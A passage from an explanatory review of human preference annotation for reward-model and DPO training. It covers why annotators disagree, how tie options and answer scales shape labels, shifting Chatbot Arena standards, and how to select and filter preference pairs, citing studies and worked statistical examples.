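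*Diverging Preferences: When Do Annotators Disagree and Do Models Know?* calls a pair "diverging" if annotators preferred different responses, unless all the preferences were slight. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 were diverging. Based on a reading of samples of these pairs, the paper sorts the likely reasons for disagreement into ten categories, often assigning more than one to the same pair.

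| Likely reason for disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
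| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal because of the model's limits | 4% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than simple noise. Their categories are plausible, but the evidence for that conclusion is indirect. No annotator judged the same pair twice, so a "length" disagreement could come from two annotators with firm opposing tastes or from an annotator whose preference changes from day to day. The percentages cover only disputed pairs, so they don't show whether length differences are more common in those pairs than in pairs annotators agree on. The definition of a disputed pair also excludes pairs on which every preference was slight, which probably include many of the near-ties.

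The number of disputed pairs doesn't show why annotators disagree either. If every annotator had an 80% chance of choosing response A over response B, four forced choices would still include at least one dissenting vote 59% of the time.

Annotators with stable preferences may still disagree because they interpret the criterion differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each will repeat the same answers on a retest, so vague instructions, as well as different values, can make annotators consistent with themselves but not with each other. To tell which is the cause, a developer has to ask annotators how they understood the criterion, or define it more clearly and see whether the disagreement shrinks.

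With enough labels per person, a statistical model can also estimate how much disagreement comes from difficult items and how much from lasting differences between annotators. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) did this in a case study and found that ambiguous items alone did not explain the disagreement. Annotators had stable tendencies, and some consistently agreed with one another. Abercrombie and colleagues' crowdworkers, by contrast, mostly disagreed with each other on items where they would also contradict themselves. The balance evidently depends on the task, so a developer can't rely on an estimate from another data set.

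### How reward models score disputed pairs

Standard training treats a minority vote as an error, whatever its cause. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each data set and tested them on 500 further examples. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's average scores, separated the two responses by 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and by 0.86 when most called a tie. When annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions, the gap was 1.34, closer to the gap for a clear winner than for a tie.

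The researchers also tested whether a small gap between a reward model's scores could identify disputed pairs. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random disputed pair as more disputed than a random one that annotators agreed on. The standard models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Training on every annotator's vote instead of the majority label made little difference.

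Their alternative gives each response a bell curve of possible scores instead of a single score. The curve's average represents the response's typical quality, and its spread represents how much annotators differ about it. During training, a score difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. The model is trained to match the share of annotators who gave each answer. It treats two responses' scores as more closely related when more annotators called the pair a tie, much as Thurstone's model treats near-copies.

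On MultiPref, this model identified disputed pairs with an AUROC of 0.615 and predicted annotators' preferences about as accurately as the standard model (66.4% against 66.3%). On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted the share of annotators giving each score from 1 to 5 identified disputed pairs best, with an AUROC of 0.648, but was slightly less accurate. So reward models can learn something about which responses divide people without losing accuracy, but an AUROC of 0.65 leaves many disputed pairs undetected. None of these models can tell firm disagreement between annotators from wavering by individual annotators, because the training data contain no repeated judgments.

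### Crowdworkers and experts

If annotators differ in lasting ways, a developer's choice of annotators will affect the labels. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every pair, so their labels can be compared directly. Jha (2026) found in *Whose Gold?* that the two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of the pairs, so screening for expertise did not ensure that they agreed.

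To compare the two groups, Jha kept the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs and named opposite winners on 9.2%. On MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparable cases. Requiring agreement within each group removes the harder pairs, but it avoids having to choose a rule for breaking split votes. Jha tried various rules on all 10,461 MultiPref pairs, and the rate of opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%.

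Noise alone could produce a 9.2% reversal rate between crowd and expert judgments. If all four annotators had an 80% chance of preferring the same response, the two groups would choose opposite winners on about 11% of the pairs on which each group agreed internally. A better test would use pairs with two votes for each response. If experts and crowdworkers were interchangeable, both experts would choose the same response in a third of these pairs. A clearly higher share would show that the groups judge differently.

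Jha also found that the groups' labels differed about as often when the two models were closely matched (48.1%) as when they were far apart (51.4%). But this comparison sorts pairs by the gap between the models, not the gap between the responses, so close responses may still be harder to judge.

The two groups differed on individual pairs but ranked the six models in the same order. Errors in opposite directions largely cancel when a ranking averages thousands of votes. The match was also partly luck, since resampling the data changed the order 28% of the time, and Jha estimates that a ranking of ten models would change 86% of the time. A reward model is trained on the individual labels, so a stable ranking is weak evidence that its training data is reliable. Jha did not test whether reward models trained on the two groups' labels would differ.

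### Different thresholds for a tie

Two annotators can disagree often without ever preferring opposite responses. Suppose they perceive every quality gap identically, and the gaps follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1.5. One calls a tie when the gap is smaller than 0.25 in either direction, and the other when it is smaller than 1. They will call ties on 13% and 50% of pairs, respectively, and give the same answer as each other on 64%. On a retest, each would repeat every answer. The two agree completely about which response is better, but a developer who didn't look at the ties would conclude that they have different tastes.

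It therefore helps to count opposite winners separately from disagreements about ties. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people comparing AI-generated research ideas gave the same answer in 44.0% of comparisons and chose opposite winners in 10.0%. In the remaining 46%, one called a tie and the other chose a winner. These cases make up about 82% of all the disagreement, compared with 63% in the study of five annotators described earlier.

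Different thresholds could explain such figures, but so could unstable judgments, since two people with the same threshold and unstable judgments would also call ties on different pairs. Tie rates by person help distinguish the two explanations, because different thresholds make one person call ties more often overall, while instability alone leaves the rates similar. Individual tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7% in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments. Comparing tie rates is fair only if software assigns pairs at random, since someone who mostly gets easy factual prompts will see more real ties.

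### Standards that shift over time

Annotators who use better models every few months may become harder to please. That would explain a trend that Chen and colleagues found in Chatbot Arena votes when they compared each pair of unchanged models only with itself at different times. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while votes for a winner fell by 1.62 points a month and ties stayed level. The "both are bad" share rose in all 14 pairs that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

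Harder prompts could have produced the same trend, because the prompts changed over time while the models stayed the same. But the rise fell only to 1.57 points a month when the researchers controlled for the prompt's language, content, difficulty and length, and for whether the conversation had several turns. On easy, single-turn English prompts, it was still 1.30 points a month. The researchers could not compare votes on identical prompts because the log contains no prompt text.

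A changing audience explains at most part of the trend. When Chen and colleagues compared each voter with their own earlier votes, the rise was 1.90 points a month among the 24,508 voters whose votes spanned at least a month. (The log identifies voters by network address, so some "voters" may be several people.) Newcomers also became stricter over time, with first votes 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later they were cast. Voters were not harsher right after seeing a strong model, which suggests that expectations changed gradually. The votes can't show whether people demanded higher quality or noticed more flaws.

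In these results, voters became much stricter without calling more ties, which is evidence against shifting standards as the cause of rising ties. Lee found a link between ties and closely matched models, so closeness is better supported as a cause. Still, the 95% interval for the monthly trend in ties runs from about −0.5 to +0.3 points, so ties could have risen by up to 5 points over the whole period. The data also end in August 2024.

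The result also depends on the "both are bad" button. If voters can choose only A, B or "tie", those who dislike both responses may well choose "tie", so stricter standards could increase ties. Discarding the "both are bad" votes could have a similar effect. Based on Chen and colleagues' figures, ties were about 23% of the remaining votes. That share rose by roughly 0.4 percentage points a month, though chance could explain the increase.

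A developer can check for shifting standards by freezing a set of prompts with their responses and mixing some of them into each month's work. If ties rise from 20% to 30% in new batches but stay at 20% in the frozen set, the cause lies in the new prompts or responses. If ties in the frozen set also rise, to 25%, a change in the annotators or their instructions probably accounts for about half of the increase. Using both new and long-serving annotators helps show whether individuals have changed or the group has. Giving each person different frozen pairs every month prevents them from repeating remembered answers.

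Subtracting the frozen set's trend assumes that standards shift equally for old and new pairs. Chen and colleagues tested a version of this assumption on "both are bad" votes. For each of 18 models, they estimated the monthly shift from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted it from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, so most of the rise was common to all the models. Only the models were frozen in their data, and voters kept bringing new prompts. Freezing the prompts and responses as well removes that source of change.

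## Choosing the answers annotators may give

Even when annotators' standards don't change, their labels on a close pair depend on which answers the developer lets them give. An annotator who sees no difference between two responses may have to guess, call a tie, or pick a winner and mark the difference as negligible. The same judgment therefore produces different training data for the reward model.

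### Answer scales in use

Meta required its Llama 2 annotators to pick the better response and grade how much better it was. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes almost the same scale, but with "marginally better" as the lowest grade. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) explains that Nvidia also forced a choice when it collected comparisons for the HelpSteer2 pairs. Its annotators could decline only when both responses were so bad that picking the better one was pointless.

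Chatbot Arena lets visitors call a tie. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) also allowed ties, and annotators marked the first response as better than, the same as or worse than the second. In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) required annotators to choose one response and then asked how confident they were.

| Scale | Answers offered | Likely label from someone who sees no difference | What the label leaves out |
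|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | One response is "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure" | A guessed winner with the lowest grade | Whether the difference was tiny or the annotator was unsure |
| Llama 3 | One response is "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better" | A guessed winner with the lowest grade | Whether the annotator saw any difference |
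| Wang and colleagues | One response is "much better", "better" or "slightly better", or "neither response is valid" | A guessed winner, "slightly better" | Whether the annotator saw any difference |
| Chatbot Arena | A is better, B is better, tie, both are bad | "Tie" | Any slight lean, and whether both responses were good or mediocre |
| Yan and colleagues | Good, same, bad | "Same" | Any slight lean, and how good both responses were |
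| Chang and colleagues | One response, plus a confidence of 0 (a guess), 1 (leaning) or 2 (certain) | A guessed winner with confidence 0 | How large the difference was |

### How the scale changes agreement

Finer answer scales give lower agreement rates for the same judgments. Suppose two annotators independently judge a pair, and each has a 30% chance of preferring A, a 30% chance of preferring B and a 40% chance of seeing no difference. If they may call a tie, they give the same answer with probability 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.3² = 34%. If they have to choose a response, and pick at random when they see no difference, each is equally likely to choose A or B, so they agree 50% of the time.

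| Answers offered | Chance of each answer | Chance of the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 50%, 50% | 50% |
| A, tie, B | 30%, 40%, 30% | 34% |
| A, B, both good, both bad | 30%, 30%, 20%, 20% | 26% |
| A or B, each with four grades | 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% on each side | 15% |

If every pair in the data looked like this, Cohen's kappa would be zero on all four scales. Raw agreement would differ only because two people are more likely to match by luck on some scales than on others.

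A tie option can also raise agreement. If the share of ties is t and decisive votes split evenly, raw agreement is t² + (1 − t)²/2. This exceeds the 50% expected from a forced choice only when ties make up more than two thirds of the answers. Agreement can therefore be well above 50% on nearly identical responses, where almost everyone calls a tie.

Developers must also decide how to score a tie against a decisive vote. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* gives half credit for this mismatch and none for opposite winners. In the example above, half credit raises agreement on the three-answer scale from 34% to 58%. A developer who changes the scale or the scoring partway through a project should therefore have annotators judge one batch under both versions, to tell whether a shift in agreement came from the responses or from the change.

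### Where forced guesses go

Guesses are harmless on average if they split evenly. They do more damage when annotators who see no difference choose based on an irrelevant feature. Suppose 22% of annotators prefer the shorter response, 18% prefer the longer one and 60% see no difference. If the undecided annotators guess evenly, the shorter response wins 52% to 48%. If six in ten of them pick the longer response because it looks more thorough, the longer response wins 54% to 46%. The reward model then learns to favor length from this pair, even though most annotators with a preference chose the shorter response.

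This may be why the lawyers in the experiment described earlier mostly stopped preferring the excellent answers once the weaker ones were longer. The lawyers had no way to record indifference, so we can't tell whether they were guessing or valued the extra length.

Wang and colleagues found that annotators favored the second response, especially when they judged the difference to be slight. Response 2 won 41.6% of comparisons and Response 1 won 36.5%. Response 2 won about 56% of the "slightly better" verdicts and about 52% of the stronger ones. Annotators may favor the response they read last when they see little difference in quality. However, stronger models may have written more of the second responses. This second explanation is plausible because annotators also scored each response's helpfulness separately, and those scores favored Response 2 by 39.3% to 33.9%.

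Pairs of identical responses would settle the question, because neither response can be better. If annotators choose the second of two identical texts 56% of the time, their preference comes from position alone. Food researchers use the same control in taste tests, serving two identical samples and letting tasters answer "no preference". With a tie option, the control also shows how often people pick a winner when there is none. If annotators pick a winner on 20% of identical pairs and 30% of near-ties, up to two thirds of the decisive votes on near-ties could be noise. Annotators can spot identical text more easily than tasters can spot identical food, so a developer may need to reword one copy, which could make it slightly better or worse.

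Shuffling the responses' positions prevents annotators' position bias from favoring one model over thousands of pairs, though votes swayed by position still add noise. Shuffling doesn't remove bias from length or style, because a response keeps those features in any position.

### The case for forcing a choice

Nvidia left out the tie option to discourage annotators from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder at small differences. Wang and colleagues offer some evidence that such differences exist. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases.

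But the way the researchers combined votes can make guesses look consistent. Three to five people judged each pair, and the researchers averaged the three most similar judgments. Suppose every annotator guesses and marks the guess as "slightly better". Three annotators will all choose the same response 25% of the time. Among four annotators, at least three will match 62.5% of the time, and among five, at least three always will. A mixture of panel sizes could therefore produce 45.5% from guessing alone. Weighted kappa rose from 0.489 to 0.843 after the researchers combined votes this way and removed widely split pairs, but for the same reason, the rise is weak evidence of how well the original annotators agreed.

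Under a simple model, a tie option adds information, even though an annotator who calls a tie may still have leaned slightly one way. Suppose each annotator perceives the quality gap plus a random error, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, and calls a tie when the perceived gap is below a threshold. Suppose also that this threshold makes 40% of answers ties when the two responses are equal, and that the true gap for a given pair is 0.1.

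| Per 100 annotators | Expected margin for the better response | Typical shift by chance | Margin divided by shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 5.0 | 10.0 | 0.50 |
| Tie allowed | 4.2 | 7.7 | 0.54 |

The tie option removes the votes closest to coin tosses, so it reduces the noise more than it reduces the margin. When the gap in quality is very small, each answer is therefore worth about 18% more than a forced choice. The advantage lasts until ties exceed about 62% of answers. On statistical grounds, it is better to allow ties, provided that annotators read just as carefully when they have the option.

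Some annotators may choose "tie" because they want to finish quickly, not because they judge the responses equal. If about 15% of annotators chose it without reading, but would have read properly when forced to pick a winner, the advantage of offering a tie option would disappear. If the same people would have picked a winner at random instead, forcing a choice would only make their inattention look like real preferences. A developer can test which happens by randomly assigning annotators to a form with or without a tie button and including some pairs with a clear winner. Careless annotators will mark some of those pairs as ties, often after very short reading times.

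### Where people draw the line for a tie

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, three panels of five experts compared Chinese paintings, and the experts' tie rates varied widely. Those who called more ties agreed less with the consensus, and the researchers suggest that excessive ties hid real differences. But each panel saw different paintings, so a panel with more close pairs would have both more ties and less agreement, even if all the experts used the same threshold for calling a tie.

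In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, 63% of the disagreements between annotators were between a tie and a decisive vote. That is not far above the 54% expected if annotators had voted independently, calling ties 23% of the time, as they did, and splitting their other votes evenly between the two responses. Their agreement when both picked a side is better evidence, with a kappa of at least 0.59 for every pair of annotators.

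Yan and colleagues found an even stronger pattern when a group of trained experts and a group hired from the public judged 209 pairs. The two groups gave the same answer on 70% of pairs and named opposite winners on only 4.5%. In about 85% of their disagreements, one group answered "same" and the other named a winner. This fits a difference in the groups' thresholds for answering "same", although the experts' training may also have helped them notice errors that the other group missed.

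Written instructions can bring annotators' thresholds for calling a tie closer together by defining a tie in terms of consequences, for example, "Call a tie if you would be equally happy to receive either response." This gives annotators a common test and makes the tie rate easier to interpret.

### Both good and both bad

A tie shows that two responses are close in quality, but not whether either is good. Chatbot Arena added a "both are bad" button on April 29, 2023. Chen and colleagues report that 18.7% of votes from May 2023 to August 2024 were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". Merging the two options would have made more than a third of votes look like ties, even though voters had judged both responses bad in nearly half of those cases.

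The button for rejecting both responses has a drawback for training, because a visitor who dislikes both may still think one is better. When visitors to the site became stricter, some who would once have picked a winner evidently rejected both responses instead, so their votes no longer recorded which one they preferred.

Meta avoided this loss in its safety data by having annotators choose a winner and separately label the safety of the responses. Touvron and colleagues could then tell pairs of safe responses from pairs of unsafe ones. They left out pairs where the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. Asking annotators to choose a winner and separately rate general quality would similarly distinguish two excellent responses from two poor ones, while still recording which response the annotator preferred.

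Scoring each response separately is a more detailed version of the same idea, but scores are a poor replacement for direct comparisons. The experts in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* both compared paintings and rated them from 1 to 5. When the researchers converted the ratings into wins, losses and ties on the same pairs, agreement was 0.31 on a version of kappa for several annotators, compared with 0.37 for direct comparisons. However, the ratings showed how good each painting was on a common scale, which the comparisons could not do.

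### Preference strength and confidence

Grades of preference strength let a developer tell large differences from small ones even when annotators must pick one response. Some developers use the weakest grade as a substitute for a tie. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) quotes a 2022 study by Bai and colleagues that left out comparisons with this grade.

Llama 2's lowest preference grade, "negligibly better / unsure", covers both a slight difference in quality and uncertainty about which response is better. An annotator who spots a wrong date in one of two nearly identical responses may be certain which is better but consider the difference slight. Someone comparing two long answers about unfamiliar tax law may suspect that one is badly wrong without knowing which. Both might choose this grade, although more time or a better-qualified annotator would help only with the tax question.

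Annotators also need to agree on what each grade means. The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) link the grades to differences in helpfulness on a five-point scale. A difference of 0 to 1 is "slightly better", 1 to 2 is "better" and 2 or more is "much better". This gives annotators a reference point, but the ranges overlap at 1. Two responses with equal scores can also count as "slightly better", so a small preference and no preference get the same grade.

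When annotators must choose a side, a separate confidence rating can show which choices were guesses. In the *PADMÉ* study, published in September 2026, six people judged 150 pairs of conversations between AI customer-service agents and simulated customers, with three people judging each pair. When two conversations were hard to separate, they were instructed to pick one anyway and rate their confidence as 0. This records any slight preference while letting the developer know not to rely on it.

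Confidence did track agreement. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.545 on the 41 pairs where all three annotators were certain and 0.270 on the other 109. In raw terms, two annotators agreed on about 77% of the first group and 64% of the second. If confidence were unrelated to agreement, chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. (Participants in the retest experiment described earlier likewise repeated their strong preferences more often than their slight ones.)

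According to Chang and colleagues' counts, two annotators who were both certain still chose opposite winners 22% of the time. Annotators also differ in how sure they must be before they call themselves certain. In one group of three who judged the same 75 response pairs, two annotators were both certain on 37 pairs, while a different two of the three were both certain on only 16.

The link between confidence and agreement may partly reflect which quality the annotators were judging. The researchers instructed the agents to perform better in one conversation than the other on friendliness, clarity or solving the customer's problem. The majority preferred the intended winner in 90% of friendliness pairs but only 62% of clarity pairs. If annotators were also more often certain about friendliness, some of the difference in alpha would come from the quality being judged rather than from their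 ability to tell when they were guessing.

### Matching the scale to the purpose

For close pairs, a forced choice with a separate confidence rating is usually the most flexible scale, though the best choice also depends on what the developer will do with the labels. The developer can later convert any choice rated as a guess into a tie, but if annotators record ties directly, their slight preferences are lost. The rating adds a second question for every pair, which paid annotators can answer in a few seconds but volunteers on a public website may resent.

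| Purpose | Suitable scale | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the direction of preference | Forced choice plus confidence, or A, tie, B with a clear definition of a tie | Either identifies most coin-toss votes |
| Training on the size of the difference | Defined grades of strength plus separate confidence | A small difference and an uncertain judgment get different labels |
| Comparing finished models with the public | A, B, tie, both bad | One click shows both the preferred response and whether people reject both |
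| Training for safety | Forced choice plus a safe or unsafe label for each response | The winner of an unsafe pair does not pass for a good response |
| Tracking whether ties are rising | A, tie, B, with the same wording and scoring in every batch | A change in the tie rate cannot come from the form |

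## Choosing which pairs to label and which to keep

With a good answer scale, developers can tell which labels are close to guesses, but only after paying for them. They can reduce this waste by choosing which pairs to send to annotators and which labeled pairs to train on. Both choices depend on how much a model can learn from a label on a close pair, and the statistical arguments about this seem to conflict.

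### How much one label can teach

Fisher information measures how precisely data can pin down an unknown quantity. In the Bradley–Terry model, one label's information about the quality gap Δ is

information = p(1 − p)

where p is the chance that the annotator picks the better response. It peaks at 0.25 when the responses tie and falls to 0.105 at Δ = 2. By this measure near-ties are the best pairs to label, yet a label on a near-tie is also the closest to a coin toss.

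The conflict arises because Fisher information measures how precisely labels estimate the size of the gap, while developers usually want to know which response is better. A hundred labels estimate the gap to within about 0.2 at a tie and about 0.31 at Δ = 2. The larger error still leaves little doubt about the winner because it is small relative to a gap of 2, whereas an error of 0.2 is as large as a gap of 0.2 and leaves the winner uncertain. By Lee's rule, confirming the better response takes about 18 decisive votes at Δ = 2 and about 1,060 at Δ = 0.2.

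A reward model doesn't estimate each gap separately, though. It learns what makes responses good in general, so the value of a label lies in what it implies about other pairs. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) analyzes a simple reward model that describes each response by a list of numbers, called features, and adds them up using a weight for each. If d is the list of feature differences between the two responses, one label's information about the weights is

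information = p(1 − p) × d dᵀ

where d dᵀ is the table of products of every two entries in d. Doubling all the differences while p stays the same quadruples the information.

Suppose there are two features, accuracy and brevity, each with a weight of 1. The last column below adds up the information about the two weights.

| Pair | Accuracy difference | Brevity difference | Gap Δ | p(1 − p) | Information |
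|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Different merits that balance | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0.25 | 2 |
| More accurate, equally brief | +2 | 0 | 2 | 0.105 | 0.42 |
| Better on both | +2 | +2 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.14 |

Near-copies and balanced pairs are both ties, but a label on the balanced pair provides 400 times as much information because the annotator has to weigh accuracy against brevity. If the responses differ in only one feature, the most informative gap is about 2.4, where 92% of annotators choose the better response. A gap of 0.2 provides only about 2% as much information. The case for labeling ties therefore applies only to clearly different responses that are equally good.

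A developer also needs variety across the batch. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes methods that pick the batch with the largest determinant of the information matrix. The determinant is zero if every pair tests the same trade-off. A thousand balanced pairs would show how annotators weigh accuracy against brevity, but not how much they care about either. Adding pairs that differ only in accuracy would let the developer estimate both.

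These methods need a value for p before anyone has judged the pair, so the developer must take it from the current reward model. When that model scores two responses equally, annotators may be split, or the model may not yet have learned a difference that annotators would see. A label is much more useful in the second case. The calculation also assumes that all annotators share one set of weights, which is false if they have lasting differences in taste.

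### Sampling pairs with a useful gap

The simplest way to get two responses is to sample one model twice. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely words. If two words have probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1, they have 94% and 6% at 0.5, and 67% and 33% at 2. Higher temperatures therefore produce more varied responses and more mistakes.

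For Llama 2, Meta sampled the two responses from different variants of the chat model at different temperatures. For Llama 3, it used models trained on different mixes of data or with different methods, so that one might be stronger at coding, for example. Using different models adds less variety if they tend to write similar answers, as a later section discusses.

The source of the responses can greatly affect how hard they are to judge. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) recounts an example from OpenAI's 2020 work on summarizing Reddit posts. Researchers agreed about 65% of the time on two high-temperature summaries from the same reinforcement-trained model, and about 80% of the time when one summary came from a more basic model and the other from a human. If every pair in each group had the same gap, those rates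 would imply gaps of about 1.2 and 2.1.

A developer who already has a reward model can widen the score gap between paired responses by generating several responses to a prompt and pairing a high-scoring one with a low-scoring one. If scores follow a bell curve, two random responses differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, the best and worst of five by about 2.3, and the best and worst of 200 by about 5.5.

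In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested how wide the gap in quality between paired responses should be for DPO. They generated 200 responses per prompt, scored them with a reward model and picked seven: the best, the worst, and those nearest the average and one and two standard deviations either side of it. They trained four language models separately on each of the 21 possible pairings and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, where another language model compares answers to 805 questions with a reference model's answers. The win rates below are for Llama 3 8B Instruct and are corrected for length.

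| Chosen response | Rejected response | Gap in standard deviations | Win rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 above average | 2 below average | 4 | 48.2% |
| 2 above average | Average | 2 | 47.8% |
| Average | 2 below average | 2 | 38.8% |
| 2 above average | 1 above average | 1 | 34.6% |
| Best of 200 | Worst of 200 | about 5.5 | 43.1% |

DPO did poorly on pairs of good responses that were close in quality, but it seems to benefit from the quality of the chosen response as well as from the gap. With a gap of 2 standard deviations, the win rate was 9 points higher when the chosen response was excellent than when it was average. When the chosen response was excellent, widening the gap from 2 to 4 standard deviations barely helped.

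The widest gap did worse than the 4-point one. Training loss was lowest on the best-and-worst pairs, which led Xiao and colleagues to suspect overfitting. Reward model errors could also contribute, since the most extreme scores are the most likely to contain large ones. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, found that pairs chosen for their wide gap under one strong reward model could be ambiguous under another of similar quality. The gap in both experiments is a reward model's estimate, since no humans judged the pairs.

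A wide gap may also be more useful when the responses are otherwise alike. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, rate a pair by dividing its difference in reward by its total difference:

DCRM = (σ(r) − 0.5) / (e + q + 1)

Here r is the difference between the reward model's scores for the two responses, and e is the number of edits, counted in word fragments, needed to turn one response into the other. The absolute difference between the log-probabilities that the starting model gives the two responses is q. If two pairs have the same r but one has a quarter of the other's total distance, its DCRM is nearly four times as high.

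Huang and Goyal tested DCRM with DPO on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public data set of about 60,000 prompts. They sampled five responses per prompt from the model being trained. Picking the pair with the highest DCRM, instead of the widest reward gap, raised Llama 3.2 1B's length-corrected win rate from 22.8% to 24.8%. Llama 2 7B's win rate hardly changed, at 22.4%. When they ignored reward and picked the most similar responses, Llama 2 reached only 14.8%, not far above its 12.6% before training, as expected from the information argument about near-copies.

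Selecting pairs with small total differences, as DCRM does, doesn't conflict with the advice to label very unlike responses, because the two methods have different purposes. The information argument is for finding out what annotators value, so every difference between responses is something to learn about. DCRM is meant to teach a model preferences that a reward model already captures, which makes any other difference noise.

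That noise can harm training when the errors consistently favor the same kind of response. Huang and Goyal built one set of pairs by always labeling the response from Gemma 2, the stronger model, as better than the one from Mistral. The chosen responses had more emojis, among other stylistic differences, and the trained models reproduced such features. Training on these pairs lowered Llama 3.2's win rate from 14.2% to 10.3%. When a reward model picked the winners in the same pairs instead, the win rate rose to 20.0%.

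Developers can also create pairs that differ in a particular way. For some Llama 3 prompts, annotators edited the response they had chosen to improve it, and Meta ranked the edited version above the original. The two versions presumably share much of their text and differ where the annotator saw something to fix. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach with models that transcribe scanned pages. They used transcriptions that repeated text endlessly as the rejected responses, and DPO cut the rate of such failures by up to 87.6%.

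### What a filter removes

After labeling, a developer can filter pairs by preference strength, by agreement between annotators or by a model's estimate of the gap in quality. Meta filtered by preference strength for Llama 3 in 2024. It used only pairs marked "significantly better" or "better" to train the reward model and to run DPO, and discarded those marked "slightly better" or "marginally better". This requires no further annotation of each pair, but it gets more expensive as close pairs become more common. If the two weakest grades grow from 30% to 60% of labels, the developer pays for 2.5 labels per usable pair instead of 1.4.

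Filtering by agreement needs several labels per pair, and agreement among a few annotators is an unreliable guide. If a developer keeps only pairs on which all three annotators agree, 69% of pairs with a gap of 2 remain, but so do 26% of pairs with a gap of 0.2. In about a third of the remaining pairs with a gap of 0.2, all three annotators chose the worse response.

A model's estimate costs little and needs only one label per pair, but it reproduces the model's mistakes, which the model may have learned from the same labels the developer wants to clean.

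Even a perfect filter loses information. Suppose a developer has one label on each of 10,000 pairs, half with Δ = 2 and half with Δ = 0.2. About 600 labels in the clear half and 2,250 in the close half favor the worse response, or 28% of the total. Dropping the close half cuts the error rate to 12% but removes all the evidence those pairs held about fine differences.

That evidence may be considerable. In the close half, annotators favor the better response by about 2,750 labels to 2,250, a margin of 500. Chance typically shifts the margin by about 70. If the better response is better for the same reason in every pair, such as citing the source of a correct answer, the labels show beyond reasonable doubt that annotators value it. If there are 50 different reasons, with 100 pairs for each, the expected margin for each is only about 10, and chance typically shifts it by as much.

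How much the developer loses by dropping close pairs also depends on how the responses in the clear pairs differ. If the close pairs differ slightly in accuracy and the clear ones differ greatly, each clear label gives about 42 times as much information as a close one about how much accuracy matters, so the developer loses little by dropping the close pairs. But if only the close pairs contain responses that differ in whether they cite sources, the reward model can't learn a preference about citations without those pairs.

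### Filtering data for reward models

Much of the evidence on reward models comes from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public data set of human choices between chatbot replies. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on it, giving each the pairs in a different order. For each pair, they averaged the ten models' differences in score between the two responses. In about a quarter of the pairs, the models on average scored the response that the human had rejected higher than the one the human had chosen.

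The researchers sorted the pairs by this average, split them into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each group. Models trained on the lowest 20% of pairs did worse than chance on held-out data. Those trained on the next 20%, where the average gap was near zero, were right about half the time. Models trained on the remaining groups did much better, though the best one was not trained on the top 10%.

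A rule such as "drop the pairs with low scores" would combine two separate problems. The reward model learned almost nothing from near-ties, while labels that contradicted the ten models made it worse. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues reversed the labels on the lowest-scoring 20% of pairs, those pairs became useful training data.

Some of the reversed labels may reflect a minority's lasting preferences rather than mistakes, and reversing those would also improve predictions of what the majority prefers. To check the ranking, the researchers had GPT-4 judge validation pairs in groups of 500. It agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the group with the highest average, 54.4% of a group with an average near zero and 16.4% of the lowest group. This supports the ranking, but GPT-4 and the reward models may share biases, such as favoring longer answers.

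Which reward model scores best also depends on the test data. On the original validation labels, the standard model scored higher than those trained with corrected or softened labels. The corrected models did better overall across three test sets, two of which used GPT-4's labels. Wang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that the standard model had fitted noise. But cleaning the test data in much the same way as the training data could favor the models trained on cleaned data.

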